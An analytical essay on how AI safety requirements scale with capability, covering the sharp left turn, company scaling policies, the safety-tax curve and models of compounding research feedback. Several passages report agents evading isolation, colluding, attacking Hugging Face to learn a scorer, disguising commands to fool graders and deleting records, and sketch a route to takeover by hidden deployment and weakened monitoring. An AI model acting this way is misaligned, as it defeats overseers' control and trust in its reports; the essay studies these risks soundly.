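Nate Soares of MIRI expects the loss of alignment to be sudden and nearly total. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some AI will eventually begin to generalise far beyond its training, applying what it has learned to very unfamiliar problems. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. At the same time, its alignment would be shallow and fail to carry over. He called this the sharp left turn and summarised the problem as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

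Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, partly by making them enjoy food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand evolution, they did not make leaving more descendants their goal. They still enjoyed sex, and they invented condoms to avoid pregnancy. Soares expects that what an AI ends up wanting will similarly differ from what its developers reward it for.

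He attributed the split to a difference in how training shapes abilities and goals. Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, and an AI with false beliefs makes mistakes that training can correct. Training does not correct goals in this way as long as they produce the right behaviour during training. A capable AI can also work out that it will achieve less of almost any goal if somebody switches it off, so its own reasoning works against any training to accept being switched off.

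Soares imagined a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Its developers conclude that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AI's improved reasoning carries over to the real world, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not. Soares stressed that this could happen without the AI rewriting itself, just as humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

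This prediction is hard to test. Soares said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, and he conceded that sceptics might remain unconvinced until it was too late. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that some observations of AI passing certain levels of capability without a turn might too.

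He was pessimistic even though his standard of safety was low. He would call an AI of general human ability safe if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that alignment was a normal scientific problem that humanity could solve if enough people worked on the hard parts. If somebody found a way to keep an AI aligned through the turn, there might be little left to solve afterwards. The argument is therefore a strong one against relying on today's methods, but it is compatible with a single very high threshold.

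Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope have argued the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capability. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) explains their reasoning. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes knows he is against making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one. If an AI can learn people's preferences at all, it can apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and it can ask when it is unsure.

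Pope also rejects the analogy with evolution. Humans can pass on ideas far faster than other animals. He argues that language models already resemble humans in this respect, so people shouldn't expect another sudden jump like the one that separated humans from other animals. Byrnes replies that this leaves out much of how knowledge grows, because people also judge which ideas make sense, discard the rest and build on what remains. An AI that did all of this for itself could go far beyond existing knowledge, and would then face choices that its trainers had never imagined.

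Byrnes illustrated the danger with a demigod who designs early humans to leave many descendants. She gives them a taste for sweet food and a drive to explore, checks that they do well in Africa, and goes away for 100,000 years. When she returns, she finds ice cream, hormonal contraception and people exploring imaginary worlds on a screen. AI developers can check much more often, and Byrnes accepted that supervision makes a considerable difference. But the idea that people would stay involved at nearly every step did not reassure him, and he ended up mostly pessimistic.

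The super-plague example is a good reason to think that an AI can know what people want in new situations. This does not refute Soares, who expected AI systems to do well on moral questions but doubted that they would keep acting on the answers.

His assumption about speed is easier to challenge. If capability jumps suddenly, developers have no chance to notice their methods failing. Shah and colleagues instead assume that progress will be roughly continuous, with no large jumps in general capability when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test their methods on each slightly stronger system and replace those that had begun to fail.

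If Soares is wrong about the leap but right that alignment is shallow, alignment would fail in many small ways instead of one large one, and developers would have to repair each failure before the next. Safety work would then have to keep pace with capability, which may rise quickly. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is continuous relative to the resources going into AI, but they think automated research could leave developers very little calendar time to react.

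### Altman's ratio and Amodei's race

After describing the new alignment techniques that OpenAI would need, Altman wrote in the company's essay that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". He did not say what level of safety would be enough. He also called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, since OpenAI had done its best safety work with its most capable models.

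The ratio of safety progress to capability progress may rise and still be too low. Suppose capability grows by 10 units a year and each unit raises the safety requirement by half a unit. If safety grows by 2 units in the first year, 3 in the second and 4 in the third, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But the requirement grows by 5 units every year, so the margin shrinks by 6 units over the three years. Under a fixed threshold, a company could let the ratio fall and still succeed if it reached the threshold in time.

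Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that "we are thus in a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Amodei hoped it would lead to something like a brain scan that could reliably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power.

In Amodei's race, interpretability has to reach a certain point before very powerful AI arrives. He thought it would probably get there within five to ten years, but that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He suggested that democratic countries could use part of a lead over their rivals to let interpretability mature before building truly powerful AI. His view is closer to a fixed threshold with a deadline than to Altman's ratio. But Amodei added that the race was not all-or-nothing,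 because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to find problems in models and so improves the odds of a good outcome.

The amount of work required may also grow with model size. By then Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, inside one medium-sized model. Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make 30 million at most about 3 per cent of the total. He described larger models as more complicated still. Researchers will have to keep pace with capability if they must repeat the work for each larger model, but they need to succeed only once if they can automate it well enough to scan a model of any size.

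### Thresholds in steps

AI companies have to write rules without knowing exactly how safety requirements should change with capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a series of capability thresholds, so that the requirement rises in steps rather than staying fixed or rising continuously.

Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to strengthen its protections to the level attached to that threshold.

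| What a model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3, against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers |
| Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop such weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
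| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and probably a written case as well |

To find out which step it was on, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had tested thoroughly. It repeated the thorough tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold buffer before each threshold, but Anthropic dropped the fixed number in 2024 because it could not predict capabilities precisely enough to justify one.

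The safeguards needed within a level are not completely fixed, since attackers keep looking for ways around them. The higher levels were also unfinished, because Anthropic had yet to set out in detail what ASL-4 would involve. In 2026 it stopped specifying safeguards for future levels. It now considers such lists too rigid and instead recommends that developers at each threshold make a strong argument that their systems are safe. This approach is more flexible but gives outsiders less to check.

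The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, which apply separately to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Critical is the highest level, so the same rule covers a model that has just reached it and one that is far more capable. But the rule limits the risk that remains after safeguards are in place and doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so OpenAI may need to know more to comply as its models become more capable.

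### Crossing a threshold before the safeguards are ready

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to reduce the risk promptly if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet in place. The company could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the model on an isolated network. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not keep them secure. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic expected to rarely need the stronger restrictions.

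In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard, became an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

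Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would mean it grew about 81-fold in the same time.

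If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it may pause, but it has not promised to. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

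The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other companies did not. A commenter replied that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that making it conditional on other companies was a massive change.

Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit, because a pause by one company does not protect people from the others. But the promise to delay doesn't apply when careless rivals are close behind, which is when a company is under the most pressure to proceed with a margin below zero. In that situation, the policy guarantees only that the company will publish an explanation.

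Even a developer that follows its rules can leave outsiders unsure whether a model is safe. Suppose an unreleased model may have crossed the developer's highest threshold for cyber attacks. The developer adds controls, limits the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and releases a restricted version a few weeks later.

The threshold would then have changed how the developer released the model, but not whether it did. Such rules should work this way if the safeguards are adequate, though outsiders would have had little time to check whether they were.

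Capability thresholds can also miss faults in a model's behaviour. Suppose the developer's next model is no more capable than the last but sometimes exceeds its permissions in internal tests. It has crossed no new threshold, so only a separate check on its behaviour would give the developer a reason to hold it back.

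## The view that the requirement peaks and then falls

Cotton-Barratt developed an intermediate view, in which the safety tax rises to a peak and then falls to a lower level that lasts. Researchers might never be able to stop working on safety, but the burden could get lighter, because the safety that AI requires can keep rising while its cost shrinks as a share of what developers spend on capability.

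### The tax as a function of capability

Cotton-Barratt measured both safety and capability in dollars or researcher-months, because a ratio between them means little if their units differ. If reaching some capability level takes $100 billion and making AI safe at that level takes $10 billion, the required tax is 10 per cent.

He drew the curve on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies spending by the same factor, because investment may differ enormously between eras of a technology. On these axes, every constant tax is a straight line at 45 degrees, and the line for 10 per cent is one tenfold step above the line for 1 per cent. The required tax rises wherever the requirement curve is steeper than 45 degrees and falls where it is shallower. He then redrew the graph with the tax on the vertical axis, where the typical curve starts low, rises to a peak and then falls to a constant level.

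The figures in this example are invented, and count all spending up to each point.

| Capability level | Capability spending ($ billion) | Required safety spending ($ billion) | Required tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early human-level AI | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild superintelligence | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Strong superintelligence | 5,000 | 700 | 14% |
| Technological maturity | 50,000 | 5,200 | 10.4% |

After the peak, the tax falls by almost four-fifths while required safety spending grows about twentyfold. The requirement never stops rising if it is measured by the safety budget alone, but that budget gets easier to afford.

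A constant safety tax can still be too low at the peak. A developer that always spends 20 per cent as much on safety as on capability spends more than enough in three of the four rows, but at mild superintelligence it spends $100 billion when it needs $250 billion. Required safety spending also rises faster on the way to the peak than the 50 per cent rate suggests. Between the first two rows, capability spending grows by $400 billion and required safety spending by $245 billion, so a developer that starts with no surplus has to spend another 61 cents on safety for every dollar it adds to capability.

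### What makes the peak hard to pay for

Cotton-Barratt listed four features of the curve that affect how hard it is for developers to coordinate on enough safety, and ordered them by his guess at their importance.

He put the height of the peak first. If the tax never exceeds 0.1 per cent, coordination should be fairly easy, but if safety ever requires 1,000 times as much investment as capability, coordination will have to be very serious. People might accept a high tax if they believed in the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) noted that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread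 over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year. But these figures measure the benefit to a whole country, and a company that pays for safety gets only a small part of it.

The second feature is how suddenly the peak arrives. A gradual rise gives developers time to move people and money into safety. If capability comes in large jumps, nearly all additional work may have to go into safety for a while after each jump. Developers could do some safety work in advance, but Cotton-Barratt noted that some of it may be possible only once AI reaches a certain level of capability.

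How long the peak lasts also matters, because people may be more willing to make a large investment once than to keep making it. Finally, the long-run level matters because competition has more time to erode a permanent tax, so even a modest one could become hard to maintain.

Cotton-Barratt drew lines for different levels of accepted risk and called them safety contours. Readers can choose a level of risk and find the tax it requires, or start from the tax they expect the world to agree to and find the risk it leaves. Suppose that at the peak a 20 per cent tax leaves a 10 per cent risk of disaster, a 50 per cent tax leaves 1 per cent, and a 300 per cent tax leaves 0.1 per cent. A world that agrees on a 20 per cent tax then accepts ten times the risk of a world that agrees on a 50 per cent tax.

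He expected the contours to lie close together for well-understood technologies, where extra safety mostly means adding backups. The wide spread he suggested for AI would narrow if developers could tell whether an investment had worked. If a failed method looks the same as a successful one, the contours may stay far apart however much developers spend.

### Why the peak might come after human-level AI

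Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak somewhere for most dangerous technologies. A technology that can't do much needs little safety. At technological maturity, when nothing important is left to discover about making the technology more capable or safer, the tax only has to cover the use of known methods. Before then, it may also have to cover unfinished research. He allows that there could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if researchers finished the safety research before they finished making the technology efficient.

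This reasoning doesn't determine where the peak is. For AI, Cotton-Barratt placed it at mild to moderate superintelligence. He assumed that early human-level AI can do only limited harm, so a low tax is enough. Bowman accepted some misalignment in such systems for a similar reason. Somewhat more capable systems could get past safeguards that hold against human-level ones, and they may arrive before researchers know how to align them. That gap would be especially wide if AI automated capability research before safety research. By technological maturity, the safety research is complete and the tax has fallen.

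### Is early AI as limited as this assumes?

Findings from 2026 cast doubt on the first part of the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally early that year could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected the robustness that agents could achieve to increase substantially within months.

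In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate through the system they used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task, but believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

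METR found that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. No single agent had to be very powerful. A single number for capability doesn't account for this effect of working together. A thousand agents that can each do limited harm may be much more dangerous as a group, so the required tax can rise when developers run more copies of the same model.

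Other incidents support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that one tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions recorded, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during tests. In one, a model mistook a real business for its fictional target and deleted some of the business's records. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Such counts also rise when more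 people use agents or report problems.

None of this proves that early AI needs a high tax. An accident can show that a developer did too little, but the required tax depends on what it would have cost to do enough. The software that the agents used for their messages did not keep its users' activity separate, and better isolation would probably have been cheap compared with training a model. The harm was also limited. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the attack exposed limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, but OpenAI said it had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability.

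Supervision may require more resources. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. These were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but a person reading the transcripts would have seen the same false record.

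Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the danger went much further. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) felt that the incident, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described a route to takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents set up a hidden deployment, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control of how it develops future AI. She thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

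The later steps are much more speculative, and the July agents were not trying to stay hidden from people. But Cotra's route shows a gap in the argument that early systems need little safety work. Early systems that can't take over by themselves could still be dangerous if they can corrupt the development of systems that could. A developer that assumes human-level AI needs little safety work may then reach the peak with monitoring it can't trust.

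A higher early tax would not necessarily move the peak. In the invented example, the tax on early human-level AI would have to rise from 5 per cent to more than 50 to become the highest in the table. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence against a tax close to zero, but much weaker evidence that the tax peaks at human-level AI.

### Does the long-run tax have to be small?

Cotton-Barratt's argument about technological maturity implies that the tax eventually becomes constant, but not that it becomes small. Much depends on which costs grow with the technology. After the peak, the tax in the invented example follows a simple formula:

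tax = F/C + p

Here C is total capability spending, F is the one-off cost of safety research, and p is the safety cost per dollar of capability. The last three rows of the table use F = $200 billion and p = 10 per cent. As capability spending grows, the research cost becomes a tiny share of it, and the tax approaches 10 per cent. If every dollar of capability needed 60 cents of safety, the tax would never fall below 60 per cent.

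In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that developing OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had cost about 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so a 10 per cent tax would fall to about 1 per cent if the larger model cost ten times as much. But having a model produce two answers every time and choosing the better one doubles the computation needed, however large the model is. Leike also warned that existing techniques would eventually stop working on more capable models, which would require new spending on research.

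He thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers could switch to a cheaper rival. Safety research done by AI could still be practical with a much higher tax. If the research would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise its cost to only 11 per cent of the development cost. This works only if the tax doesn't grow much from one generation of models to the next, because otherwise the costs compound.

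Developers might also keep the long-run tax down by paying for expensive safety only where they need it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are fewer than 1 per cent of the total. If 1 per cent of tasks used agents that cost 11 times as much, the total bill would rise by 10 per cent. But those tasks are hard to identify. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, first made contact through a routine tool for installing software.

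### Philosophical competence

Will Aldred objected to Cotton-Barratt's account, arguing that the problem of philosophical competence could keep the safety tax high long after the supposed peak. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions that have no agreed method, such as what is worth valuing. A strongly superintelligent system might follow instructions and still help people make a permanent mistake about what kind of future to build. Carlsmith also takes the problem seriously, and argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

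*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* gives a reason to expect AI to be worse at philosophy than at other subjects. Once people learn how to study a problem formally, they usually stop calling it philosophy, as happened with logic and physics. The remaining problems are ones for which people can neither train an AI well nor judge whether they have succeeded. More spending on alignment might not help. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a competent philosopher should be uncertain about the nature of values, while alignment training pushes an AI towards certainty that it should serve people. The training might therefore suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.

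A commenter on that essay replied that one system need not do everything. Some systems could do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents, others could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and others could just follow instructions. The commenter was not sure this would remove the conflict. *Can AI do philosophy?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more hopeful. It argues that AI could work on philosophy quickly because philosophy needs no laboratory, and that whatever allows humans to make philosophical progress can plausibly be copied.

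Cotton-Barratt's framework can accommodate Aldred's objection because it allows for several peaks and for different kinds of safety that matter at different times. The tax for keeping AI under control could peak at mild superintelligence, and the tax for making it philosophically competent could peak later. But if developers can't recognise good philosophy, they may not know when they have done enough work on it, and the contours for that second peak would stay far apart.

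## What compounding feedback implies under each view

Compounding feedback leaves safety researchers less time before each new capability level, but if AI also speeds up their work, they may learn as much in that time as they would otherwise have learned over many years. The outcome depends on how much safety improves, and how much the safety requirement rises, with each unit of capability.

### Safety gained per unit of capability

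Suppose capability grows by 10 units a year and safety by 2, so developers gain 0.2 units of safety for each unit of capability. If AI triples the speed of both kinds of research, capability grows by 30 units a year and safety by 6, which is the same ratio. Developers reach each capability level in a third of the time, but they know as much about safety when they get there as they would have without the acceleration.

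The same holds when the speeds change along the way. Let a(C) be the rate at which capability grows when it stands at C, and let b(C) be the rate at which safety grows at that point. Over any short period, the gain in safety divided by the gain in capability is b/a. Adding up these gains, from the starting level to C, gives the safety level that developers have when capability reaches C:

S(C) = S at the start + ∫ (b/a) dC

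The time they take to get there is:

time = ∫ (1/a) dC

If AI speeds up safety and capability research by the same factor, the factor cancels in the formula for safety, and each capability level is reached sooner. Under compounding feedback, the factor grows with capability, but it still cancels as long as it is the same for both kinds of research at each level. The safety requirement depends on capability and not on the date, so the margin at each level also stays the same. Transfer loss doesn't change this result if methods stop working because systems become more capable, rather than because time passes.

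Only unequal acceleration changes the margin. The margin grows while b/a is greater than the slope of the requirement curve and shrinks while it is smaller. In a rate race, developers with no margin left therefore need b/a to at least equal the slope. Under a fixed threshold that they have already met, the slope is zero.

Models of AI development often drop calendar time in this way. For instance, the 2026 paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* measures time in accumulated research capacity instead of months.

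### Three kinds of growth and three requirements

An invented example shows how the views differ. Capability starts at 1 and safety at 2, with rates in units per year. In the baseline case, capability grows in proportion to its own level while safety grows steadily. In the capability feedback case, only capability research speeds up. In the shared feedback case, capability and safety research speed up by the same factor.

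| Case | Capability rate, a | Safety rate, b | Safety level at C | Time until C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | C | 1 | 2 + ln C | 3.0 years |
| Capability feedback | C² | 1 | 3 − 1/C | 0.95 years |
| Shared feedback | C² | C | 2 + ln C | 0.95 years |

We compare each case with three possible requirements: a fixed threshold of 4.5 that developers must reach by C = 20, a requirement of 0.5C that is proportional to capability, and a requirement of 1 + 0.8 ln C that rises more slowly as capability grows.

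| Requirement | Baseline | Capability feedback | Shared feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 by C = 20 | Met, with S at about 5.0 | Missed, with S at 2.95 | Met, with S at about 5.0 |
| 0.5C | Fails near C = 8.2 | Fails near C = 5.6 | Fails near C = 8.2 |
| 1 + 0.8 ln C | Always met | Fails near C = 10.9 | Always met |

The baseline and shared-feedback columns are identical, although capability reaches 20 about three times as fast with shared feedback. When safety keeps falling short of the proportional requirement, equal acceleration changes only when the failure happens, moving it from 2.1 years after the start to less than 11 months.

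Safety can grow more slowly than capability without failing. By the time capability reaches 20 in the baseline case, it is growing by 20 units a year and safety by 1. But the logarithmic requirement is growing by 0.8 units a year, so safety's margin over it has widened from 1 to 1.6.

A system can still be safe while its margin is shrinking. With capability feedback and the logarithmic requirement, the margin starts to shrink at C = 1.25, less than three months into the example, and runs out about eight months later, near C = 10.9. Somebody who noticed the change at once would have those eight months to respond, but checking only whether the current system was safe would reveal no problem until the margin had gone.

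Under the fixed threshold, safety can fall behind capability without harm once developers have met the threshold. In the baseline case, they reach a safety level of 4.5 when capability is about 12.2. They could then stop all safety research and still meet the threshold at C = 20 and beyond. With the logarithmic requirement, stopping at that point would be safe only until capability reached about 79.

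Equal acceleration leaves less time to check the work. In the baseline case, developers meet the fixed threshold six months before capability reaches 20. With shared feedback, they meet it only 12 days before. If they misjudged the threshold slightly, or need a month to confirm that their methods work, they won't find out before capability reaches 20.

The limit is harsher in the capability-feedback case. Safety never exceeds 3, because capability would become infinite after exactly one year and safety gains only 1 unit in that time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the general condition for such a runaway. Capability becomes infinite in finite time if its growth rate is at least a constant multiple of its own level raised to a power p greater than 1. It does not if p is 1 or less and the multiple stays bounded. The baseline case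 has p = 1, and the two feedback cases have p = 2. No real system can become infinitely capable, and the paper shows how limits on energy, memory and bandwidth can rule out a runaway. But capability could still pass through the dangerous range before reaching any of these limits.

### The objection about units

Growth rates depend on the choice of scale, so someone could object that the ratio of two growth rates is meaningless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts a version of this objection and treats its gap between capability and control as conceptual shorthand unless both are defined on a common scale.

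The objection is right about growth rates on their own. Suppose testers measure capability with an exam whose top mark is 1, and the score equals 1 − 1/C. With capability feedback, the score rises at a constant rate of 1 per year, from 0 to 0.95 in 0.95 years. Safety also grows by 1 unit a year. On this scale, AI progress looks steady and safety appears to match it, but the developers still miss the fixed threshold.

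Only the scale has changed, so it is a mistake to compare the two growth rates without restating the requirement. On the exam scale, the proportional requirement of 0.5C becomes 0.5/(1 − score), which rises from 0.5 at a score of 0 to 10 at a score of 0.95, so the last few marks require far more safety than the first few. With the requirement restated, safety falls short at exactly the same system as before.

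Changing the capability scale multiplies b/a and the slope of the requirement curve by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger. This answers the objection as far as the derivation goes, but nobody can use the comparison without first specifying R(C).

Jafari and colleagues propose measuring capability on a fixed, public set of tests. On their scale, a gain of one unit means that a model's average loss, relative to the lowest loss thought possible, has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Two researchers using this scale would agree on how fast capability was growing, but they could still disagree on how much more safety each unit requires, because a model that makes fewer errors on a test may be slightly or much more dangerous.

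### Feedback with diminishing returns

Compounding feedback may also be weaker or shorter than the example assumes. Each improvement in AI makes research more productive, but later improvements are also harder to find. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combined these two effects in a reproduction number, much like the number that tells epidemiologists whether an infection will spread:

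reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) / hardening

The potential gain is how strongly a better AI raises the productivity of later research. Human review, limited capacity for experiments and other bottlenecks reduce this gain before it reaches a new model. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult. If the potential gain is 4, half of it survives and hardening is 1.6, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.5 / 1.6 = 1.25. Small improvements build on one another from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

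Progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. A company can make rapid gains by adding computing power and staff while its reproduction number stays below 1. It can also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary. How steeply test scores rise is therefore poor evidence of whether compounding feedback has begun.

The length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.25, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 25 per cent per cycle, however much computing power the company adds. If it takes six months to turn research into a new model that does research, the effect takes at least about 19 months to double.

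Burtsev's reference scenario puts today's capability at 0, human-level general AI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current approach at 1, all positions he chose for illustration. Hardening rises from 2 today to 4 at human level and 10 at superintelligence. If the gain surviving the bottlenecks stays at 5, the reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 1.25 to 0.5. It reaches 1 at a capability of 0.6, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and beyond that point progress would continue but no longer compound. A new architecture could raise the limit and restart the compounding.

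If safety must clear a fixed threshold, the risk is that such a burst pushes capability past the dangerous level before developers meet that threshold. If capability levels off below the dangerous level, safety researchers can take their time catching up.

Under a rising requirement, a burst can push the margin below zero for a while. Suppose each unit of capability raises the requirement by 1 unit and the margin starts at 1. During a one-year burst, capability grows by 10 units and safety by 6, so the margin ends the year at −3. Capability growth then slows to 1 unit a year while safety grows by 3, so the margin takes another 18 months to return to zero. In all, it is below zero for 27 months. If the hazard during that time is 0.1 per cent a month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 3 per cent. If the hazard is 2 per cent a month, the chance is about 42 per cent. The hazard can't be inferred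 from the growth rates.

One company's figures may also understate the feedback, because companies copy one another's methods and use one another's tools. Burtsev showed that an industry can pass the critical point even when no company has passed it alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, which is above the critical point of 1. Safety improvements can spread in the same way, so the companies' margins depend partly on whether they share safety methods as readily as capability methods leak between them.

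### Work that AI can't hurry

The cancellation fails if some safety work is limited by calendar time. A person can read only so many pages of a model's reasoning in a day. Boards need time to meet, legislatures need months or years to act, and observing how a model behaves over six months of real use takes six months. More capable AI may help people prepare for these steps, but it doesn't shorten them by the same factor as it shortens research done on a computer.

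Starting from the baseline case, suppose that 60 per cent of safety progress comes from work that AI can speed up and 40 per cent from work that it can't. AI then speeds up capability research and the first kind of safety work equally.

| Speed-up | Time until C = 20 | Safety level at C = 20 | Margin, threshold of 4.5 | Margin, logarithmic requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
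| 2 times | 1.5 years | 4.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 3.9 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 times | 11 days | 3.8 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

Safety research misses the fixed threshold at any speed-up above about 1.7 times. Most of the loss has occurred by a tenfold speed-up, which removes nine-tenths of the contribution from slow work, and the rest of safety research keeps pace however fast AI gets. The logarithmic requirement rises slowly and is still met in every row. Fast progress is therefore a problem here under a high fixed threshold, although people sometimes assume it is mainly a problem for those who believe in a rising requirement.

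This effect depends on slow work making up a larger share of safety research than of capability research. Capability research also includes slow work, since companies have to wait for data centres, training runs and managers' approval. If slow work made up 40 per cent of both kinds of research, it would hold them back equally and the cancellation would return. The share may be larger in safety research because capability researchers can often tell from a test score whether a change has worked, while safety researchers may need people to judge evidence that a model could have faked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows for the imbalance by assuming that part of safety research uses no computing power.

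Company rules have the same problem. Anthropic's policy calls for a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In the baseline case, capability takes about eight months to go from 10 to 20, so at least one report would come out in that time. With shared feedback, it takes 18 days. Safety at each level of capability is the same in both cases, but with shared feedback, systems could become twice as capable between two reports without anyone outside the company knowing.

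Development can also speed up for reasons that do nothing for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if racing makes companies develop AI twice as fast, each generation of systems has half as long to contribute to safety research before it is replaced. This is consistent with the cancellation, which applies when better AI speeds up all research, so that each generation does more safety work per month. When a race makes companies put more money and staff into capability, the systems at each level are no better at safety research than before, and they have less time to do it.

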